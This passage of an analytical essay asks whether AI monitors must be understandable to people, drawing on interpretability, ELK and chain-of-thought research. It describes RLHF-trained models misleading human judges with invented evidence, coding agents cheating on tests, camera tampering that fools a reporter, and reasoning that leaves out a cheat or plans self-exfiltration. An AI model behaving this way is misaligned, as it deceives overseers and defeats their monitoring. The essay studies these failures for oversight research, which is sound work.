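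Another theorem would be more damaging if it applied to AI. Rao claims that for a random function with yes-or-no outputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. His proof adds up each possible explanation's chance of doing better. This works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but there are far too many explanations of nearly full length for the total to stay small.

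But trained networks are very different from random functions. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has a complexity of at most 128 billion bits, plus a short program to run it. A table of its answers to every 100-token prompt would have 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, so the weights are already a highly compressed description of the model's behaviour. This compression is possible because the behaviour is full of regularities, which an explanation can also use. However, no one can read all those weights and understand them, and Rao's theorems give no method for finding a shorter description that works well enough.

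### Explaining less of the system

An explanation can be simpler if it covers fewer inputs. Rao defines a local explanation as one that only has to match the model in a neighbourhood of a particular input. An explanation's worst error in that neighbourhood can't exceed its worst error over all inputs, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate there as the best global one.

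Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. For a smooth function, he builds a global explanation by dividing the input space into boxes and listing one output per box. With ten divisions along each dimension, three dimensions need 1,000 boxes and a hundred dimensions need 10¹⁰⁰. He claims that a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. His proof is sound for small neighbourhoods. If the output changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a single constant is accurate enough within a radius of 0.05. For larger neighbourhoods, he describes a program that finds the right small region and returns its constant, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store all the constants.

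The number of dimensions that matter may also be much smaller than it appears. Rao points out that real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, so 1,000-dimensional data might lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. With ten divisions per dimension, that would reduce the number of boxes from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰, still far too many for a person to read.

Monitors gain more from ignoring most of what the system does. Let p be a test for the property of interest, such as whether the agent edited a test file. A monitor that sees the system's output f(x) only has to compute p, which can be a single rule even if K(f) is enormous. A monitor that sees only the prompt x has to compute p(f(x)) without the output, which is usually harder but can still be trivial. For example, if the harness blocks all changes to test files, a program that always outputs "no" is correct for every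 prompt.

Rao's gap theorem still applies to the property being monitored, because any monitor simpler than that property must be wrong about some input. But the relevant complexity is that of the property, not the whole system. A proof that nobody can understand a frontier model would therefore not rule out a good monitor that people can understand.

### Short programs that explain nothing

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which makes it a poor measure of what people can understand. A student could write a few pages of code that search every possible continuation to the end of a chess game and, given enough time, play perfectly. Perfect chess therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity and counts as interpretable by Rao's definition. But the program's explanation of why a particular move wins would be a tree of variations far too large to read.

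Computers have searched every chess position with up to seven pieces, and the resulting endgame tables give the outcome of best play for each of these hundreds of trillions of positions. In one of them, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. A grandmaster might explain some stretch of the play by saying that White is bringing the king closer, but for many of the moves the only available reason is that every alternative takes longer or loses the win. The table also shows that the position two half-moves later is a win in 548, but this doesn't help explain the move.

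Long descriptions can also be easy to understand. A telephone directory is highly complex because no short rule determines who has which number, but anyone can use it and check an entry.

The endgame table is a counterexample to a sweeping version of the simplicity premise. Suppose a company wants to flag every move by which a superhuman chess engine turns a won seven-piece endgame into a draw or a loss. A monitor that looks up each position in the table will never miss such a move, which makes it better at this task than any person. Its mechanism still takes only two sentences to explain. The table's makers started from every checkmate and worked backwards, marking each position from which one side could force a position already marked as won. People can understand how this monitor reaches its verdicts without being able to see from the board why a particular verdict is right.

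Exhaustive checking works for small chess endgames because checkmate has an exact definition and a computer can go through all the positions. Full chess has far too many positions for this. Most of the properties people would like to monitor, such as whether an agent misled the user, have no exact definition, and a computer can't go through all the cases.

### Paying for shorter explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's calculations into steps that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such accounts to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, and measures each proof's length roughly by the arithmetic it requires.

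Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then worked out how the models did it. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight the parts of the input they draw on. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower whole number, then copied the numbers in proportion to their weights. Given 30 and 31, a model put more than three-quarters of the weight on 31, so it usually output 31.

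Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and an argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. For any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to use the worst case, in which that part contributes as much as possible to wrong answers. The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
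|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation: run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's division into parts, which the proof checks separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | A fuller account of what each part does | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is only sixteen times shorter than the cubic one, but the guarantee drops by 25 points. The models are the same throughout, so the lost points measure how much of their accuracy the shorter proof fails to establish. Better explanations recovered some of the loss. When Gross and colleagues left one refinement out of the sub-cubic proof, it guaranteed only 34.9%.

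Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was leftover terms with no visible structure. These had little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they might combine, and that allowance grows with each part of the network. It was already large in the single-layer models they studied, which they call a toy setting. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity together.

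Brute force is the least enlightening proof but gives the strongest guarantee. The program is short because it only runs the model on every input and counts the right answers, so it would count as simple by Kolmogorov complexity. Gross and colleagues' measure ranks it last, much closer to how a person would rank it as an explanation. Their results also suggest a gradual trade-off between simplicity and the strength of the guarantee, rather than Rao's impossibility. Some simplifications barely weaken the guarantee, while others make it nearly useless.

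### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Statisticians have argued about a similar trade-off for decades. Leo Breiman, who developed the random forest, claimed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. His main example was the decision tree, which uses a series of simple questions to reach a prediction. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees each grown with some randomness, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

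In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. Rudin's explanation uses Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If there are enough of them, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

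Rudin also objected to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. This is Rao's gap theorem in plain words, but Rudin drew a different lesson, that the model should be interpretable in the first place.

Her examples mostly involve data in which each column already means something, such as a person's age. No one has found a short list of rules that writes software or holds a conversation. More readable language models, such as transformers with most of their weights set to zero, have lost some capability. Monitors have a better chance of being simple without losing capability than the systems they watch, because predicting one property is closer to predicting rearrest than to writing software. But simple monitors can still miss a lot. Ghosh's fixed rules and keyword search each missed more than half of the cheats that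 his language model caught.

#### Concepts that become clearer, then stranger

Opacity may also not increase steadily with ability. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019) describes a curve conjectured by Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent useful concepts properly and end up with muddled ones. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and more like those people use, so interpretability rises again. Past human level, it falls permanently as models adopt better concepts that people don't have.

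If the curve is right, the monitored systems of one period could be easier to understand than their predecessors, but we could infer little from this about their successors. The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nonetheless be read from its activations, as we would expect if strong systems tend to converge on the same useful concepts.

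In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a result closer to the curve's final descent. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained small classifiers to detect six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, in the model's activations, using positions that experts had labelled. Their best method was about 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy was typically 50–65%.

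Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations that win games. But they compared layers of one model, while Olah's curve compares models of different strength. Later layers have to choose a move, and they may discard information they no longer need. A classifier that can't find the human concept also doesn't show what, if anything, has replaced it. The models probably also relied partly on familiar arrangements, because detection of well-placed knights fell from 84% to 72% on games that started with shuffled pieces.

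#### Describing a storm without its molecules

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex systems, like weather or living things, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of interacting parts. They doubt that anyone can compress such a system into a mechanistic account that a person could grasp, and they cite years of disappointing results. They recommend studying models from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network.

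The comparison with weather supports only part of the simplicity premise. No one can follow a storm molecule by molecule, yet forecasters understand a good deal about it in terms of pressure and fronts. These terms leave out almost everything about the molecules but keep what matters for whether it will rain. A monitor likewise needs a description that keeps what matters for the property it checks. Hendrycks and Hiscott give good reasons not to expect a complete description of a system's parts, but they assume in their proposal that some higher-level description is worth having.

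### What the reader already knows

Kolmogorov complexity (K) depends on the computer that runs the program. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Rao regards this constant as negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but it matters for human readers, because the background they need is large compared with what they can take in at once. "The knight can't move because it is pinned" is a complete explanation to a chess player, but a beginner first has to learn that a pinned piece would expose a more valuable piece if it moved. The level h in the argument therefore depends on who is reading, and education can raise it.

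In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether even the best players' understanding of chess could be improved. They tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line consistently scored higher. This produced many candidates, some of them familiar and others useful in only one position. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. They required this weaker version to agree with the final one on the best move less than 20% of the time,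 so that it had something to learn. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were not better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

The grandmasters first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept in words.

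| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined results rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move in front of the enemy king, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately. This seemingly pointless detour exposes the king, so AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

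The gains are encouraging but hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The test puzzles may also have been easier than the first set. Because the researchers had removed nearly all the candidates before any human saw them, the results don't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

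Even where the players did learn, it isn't clear that they could have explained what they had learned. Schut and colleagues admit that a human may not see what the examples of a concept have in common. A player who can't explain a concept could still use it to recognise good moves and perhaps judge another player's, which is useful in a monitor, but would have more trouble justifying those judgments to others. Teaching is also slow, and these were some of the best-prepared students in the world, learning a game with fixed rules from a reliable teacher. An AI system that knew it was under suspicion might teach less reliably.

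Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for machine concepts to make them easier to discuss. They concede that a long enough description in existing words might convey any concept. But without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". New words also remind researchers that a machine concept might not match a human one. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive reviews and call it "sentiment", they may assume it matches the human idea. The same risk arises when a monitor relies on an internal feature that someone has labelled "deception".

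One method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. Researchers tested it on Gemma, a small Google model. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

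Diversity is a human concept that the researchers taught to Gemma. For monitoring, it is more useful for people to learn the model's own concepts, and the researchers tested this once. They trained a word on pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low, so that the word would capture what Gemma considers a good response. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for the opposite, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes, which fits the low ratings it often gave to refusals. The effect on the ratings was modest, with averages of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

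People can use the word to request answers that Gemma rates highly before they know what those answers have in common, and they can learn part of this from a few experiments. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people who had used the word could then predict Gemma's ratings of new answers. Such a test would measure how much people had learned from using the word, much as the error in rebuilding activations from a written description roughly measures how much the description leaves out.

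## Why people want to understand the monitor itself

Even if a monitor is reliable, people need a reason to believe that it is. According to the reliance premise, they have such a reason only if they can understand the monitor or its evidence. One reason to accept this premise is that someone who understands a monitor may spot errors that its tests missed. Another is that an opaque monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches. And if people check one opaque monitor with another, they need a reason to trust the second one too. The main objection is that people rely on many things they don't understand, such as medicines, because somebody has tested them.

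### Errors that tests miss

Suppose the company with the coding agent tests its keyword rule on a thousand old transcripts in which every cheat involved editing a test file, and the rule gets a perfect score. A programmer who reads the rule will still see at once that an agent could cheat by redefining "equals" without triggering it.

A test can even confirm a dangerous mistake. In a well-known medical case, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. Testing on more records of the same kind would have shown the same pattern, but a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send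 home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change how much weight asthma carried.

Understandable evidence gives less protection than an understandable mechanism. A person can check an alarm by reading the passage the monitor quotes, but a missed cheat raises no alarm, so there is no quoted passage to check. A monitor with an opaque mechanism and excellent evidence can therefore have few false alarms and an unknown number of misses. To help people find the misses, it would also have to give evidence when it finds no cheating, perhaps by listing each code change and why it is harmless, and people would have to check some of those lists.

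### Mistakes that models share

A monitor that is a copy of the agent is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Using a different model may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes.

They needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

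κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that have the same accuracy and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for shared wrong ones, or 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, compared with 0 for unrelated models.

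Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

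Even without favouritism, a judge that has no answer key will tend to accept the answer it would have given itself, whether or not that answer is right.

The researchers also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Such similarity can reduce the safety gained by adding monitors. If two monitors each miss 10% of cheats and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of cheats get past both, but if they miss the same cheats, 10% do. However, the study covers exam-style questions rather than misconduct, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' bias.

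If a monitor is likely to make the same mistakes as the model it checks, that is a reason to want a different kind of monitor, but not necessarily one that people understand. A fixed rule applied to a log of file changes is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, but an opaque classifier trained on very different data might also avoid them. People are useful for the same reason, as long as their mistakes differ from the models' mistakes. That difference may be shrinking, since Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

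### Monitors that check monitors

If the company doesn't understand monitor A, it could have monitor B check A's verdicts. But if it doesn't understand B, it has the same problem, and adding monitor C would only postpone it. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced the first step of this problem when they used AI agents to analyse other agents' transcripts.

The chain has to end in something that people can establish for themselves. This could be a monitor they understand or a test with a known result. For example, people can test a digital thermometer without understanding how it works by putting it in melting ice and seeing whether it reads 0°C. If it passes, they can use it to check other thermometers. Opaque monitors alone can't justify trust, but a good enough test would end the regress.

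### The diamond in the vault

Melting ice makes a good test because people already know its temperature. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the people setting the test don't know the answer.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has represented internally but that people can't see in its output. For example, a system might guard a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes footage from the vault's camera and a plan for operating the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos they would approve. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it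 still shows the diamond in place. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering.

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera.

They first examine training a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is a monitor with excellent access to the system. People train it on simple situations, where they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

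- A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and works out whether it lies inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
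|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has obviously taken it | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and the camera hides this | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can supply reliable training data, and the reporters give the same answers in both. In the third, the people labelling the video would write "yes". Including such examples in the training data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the labels, including the mistaken ones.

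The owner could stage thefts that fool the people labelling the videos, and then correct the labels. The corrected labels would count against a reporter that simulates the labellers. But a reporter that simulates the better-informed people who staged the thefts would still match the corrected labels, and it would miss any theft that fooled those people too.

Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject this one because it could produce a human simulator, though they don't predict that it would. If both reporters pass every test that people can set, people need to know something about how the reporters reach their answers to tell them apart, which is a better reason to look inside a monitor than a general dislike of opacity.

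That knowledge might not have to be in a form people can understand. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay, by detecting when the predictor expects to see the diamond for an unusual reason. In principle, a program could do this without anyone understanding the usual reason or the unusual one.

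### Convincing people without being right

Training can also make people's mistakes more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model that imitates people's judgments produces the training scores, so a convincing wrong answer can score as well as a right one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of about 7 billion weights each. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged the models' work on 250 problems per task, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more for correct judgments.

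The table shows the change in how often people accepted the model's work, how often their judgments were wrong, and how often they accepted incorrect work. The last figure covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| What the training rewarded | Change in acceptance | All judgments that were wrong | Wrong work that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that a model of careful evaluators would accept | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
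| Answers that a model of chatbot users would prefer | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs that pass the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The work itself hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points after the training based on chatbot users' preferences. After the training in the first row, people judging the answers were wrong more than half the time.

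The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented better evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt was more readable and passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

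Those models were weak by today's standards, and the judges had little time, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Later work has found related problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language on a benchmark called Marketplace, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) connects this to earlier findings that people tend to prefer answers they already agree with. A good argument for a wrong answer is much harder to notice than excessive flattery.

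The judges in Wen and colleagues' study could follow the models' arguments, but the arguments still misled them. To justify relying on a monitor, people therefore need evidence they can check as well as understand, such as an altered test file that a programmer can inspect. If a monitor explains its verdict only in persuasive prose, people may become more confident without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

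### Relying on what has passed its tests

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for half a century to stabilise patients' moods, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They justify these treatments by experience and by randomised trials, which compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't.

Doctors have also gone wrong by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials refuted the theory. Researchers had reason to hope that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of these supplements early because the people taking them developed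 more cancer and died more often. About half of the drugs that reach large, late-stage trials fail there, despite promising earlier results.

Some bioethicists conclude that an opaque medical AI system should be acceptable if it performs well in tests. If it detects more cancers than a transparent system, choosing the transparent one means missing cancers. Doctors' own judgments are often opaque too, since the reasons a person gives for a decision may not be what produced it. On this view, the pneumonia model's prediction about asthma was correct for patients under existing care, and the error would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Regulators should therefore approve a system only for the uses in which it has proved accurate, and hospitals should keep checking it. Other bioethicists reply that patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output well, so a less accurate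 system that doctors understand may sometimes do more good.

The case for testing is just as strong for some monitors. A company that chose Ghosh's keyword search over his opaque language model would accept 42 missed cheats to get a readable rule.

### Where testing runs out

To test a monitor, someone has to know which runs contain cheating. Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks guarantee this, because a model can pass them only by cheating. There is no similar way to identify a theft that fools everyone who could label it. Even the human labels were uncertain for the security analyses that a jury of models graded badly.

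A monitor's test results may also fail to carry over to new conditions. One kind of detector, which reads a model's activations, had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. When Wen and colleagues tried this kind of detector on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, it did little better than guessing. Monitored systems can also change in response to a monitor. If training rewards an agent for getting past its monitor, the monitor's old test results will soon be out of date.

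Showing that a monitor rarely fails takes a very large number of tests. If a monitor misses a share p of cheats, the chance that it catches all of n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% whenever p is above roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on n cheats is good evidence only that the monitor misses fewer than about 3/n of them. Even if Ghosh's 55 cheats were a random sample, the language model that caught them all could still be missing around 5% of cheats like these. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, the company would need to test it on about 30,000 cheats and find no misses. Testers may be able to produce that many edited test files, but they would struggle to produce that many realistic examples of something no agent has yet done.

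The reliance premise is therefore too strong. People can also be justified in relying on an opaque monitor if they have tested it against known answers, in conditions close enough to those of its use, and on enough cases to reveal the failures that matter. This exception covers a lot of ordinary monitoring. It is least useful for new kinds of misconduct that a capable system hides well, because people have few known answers to test the monitor against. The premise and the argument that depends on it still largely hold for those cases.

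### What European law asks overseers to understand

The EU's AI Act combines some understanding with a good deal of reliance on tests. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
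- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

*Article 13*, in the same Commission text, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in testing and list any known circumstances that might affect its accuracy. They must cover the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable".

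Neither article requires anyone to understand how the whole system works. An overseer who knows what the system is for, how well it did in tests and when it is likely to fail has roughly the knowledge a doctor gets from a drug's label. This also weakens Rao's suggestion that the transparency article may require a contradiction, because people can interpret an output correctly without a short description of the system that produced it.

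Awareness of automation bias may be the hardest of these duties to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats it as a requirement of effective oversight, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that careful people with a financial incentive to be right can still be misled. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause over-reliance.

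The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

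## Monitoring the reasoning that models write in words

If an AI system writes out its plans in ordinary language before it acts, a much less capable monitor may be able to catch misbehavior, and a person can check the passage that the monitor quotes. OpenAI's experiment used GPT-4o in this way to monitor a stronger coding agent. Readable reasoning increases d, the amount by which a reliable monitor can be less capable than the system it monitors, and so raises h + d, the level at which the conflict begins. This helps only while systems keep writing down what matters in words the monitor can follow.

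### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect models' written reasoning to be useful. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to, and on hard enough tasks they need to. The second reason is stronger, because a model could lose or override the habit, while the need follows from the way transformers work.

A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer passes its results only to the layers above it, for the current token and for later ones. Suppose a network has 100 layers and can do one step of a calculation in each. After 100 steps it reaches the top and has to produce a token. That token enters at the bottom with the rest of the text, and the network gets another 100 steps that can build on the first 100. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through written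 text at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The second conclusion is less secure because, although models learn to use words as people do by training on human text, nothing in their architecture prevents them from using words with meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

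A model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks helps a monitor only if the dangerous act requires extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside servers, which takes planning. But an agent with routine access to important systems might do great harm with one command. As models become able to work out more within their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

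Training can also make the reasoning less useful. If developers reward only correct results, the wording may drift from normal language. If they grade the reasoning itself, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive, the model may learn to write what the graders like. Grading only the final answers can have a similar effect on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

### Necessary reasoning that omits the cheat

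A model that can't do a task without written reasoning may still leave out the part a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues prove this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the property being monitored, they show that:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

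The left side is all the information the reasoning provides about the output beyond what the prompt provides. The first term on the right is the part about the property, and the second is the rest.

Suppose the coding agent uses one of two algorithms with equal probability and, independently, cheats half the time. Its output then has two bits of uncertainty, one for each choice. If the agent needs its chain of thought to work out the algorithm but never mentions the cheat there, the chain of thought gives one bit of information about the output and none about whether it cheated.

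*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) claims the first experimental demonstration of such failures. The monitor in its tests must judge whether a given attribute was among the key factors behind the model's answer. One of the paper's scores requires the reasoning to reveal this only when the model needed the reasoning to reach the answer. Even then, a monitor could fail if a user's remark about the answer they hope for determined which of two long derivations the model attempted but appeared in neither.

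### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easy-to-run check of whether written reasoning is readable and complete. A language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether it contains every step that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. Reasoning in an unreadable code could score 0 for legibility but 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step.

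Emmons and colleagues scored five models on difficult problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They counted only problems a model had solved, so that confusion on questions beyond its ability would not lower its scores. The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
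| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

They had first tested the scoring by damaging good reasoning. Encoding or garbling the text cut its legibility to 50% or less. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left the remaining text as legible as before.

The near-perfect results show that people could read what these models wrote while solving hard exam problems. They are weaker evidence about misconduct, because the models had nothing to hide. A model that remembered an answer and wrote out a textbook derivation would also get full marks, even if the derivation played no part in producing the answer. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a complement to tests on deliberately evasive models, and as a way to notice early when a change in training or design has made the reasoning harder to read.

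### Testing whether a monitor can use the reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced the g-mean² score, measures more directly what a monitor can learn. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three kinds.

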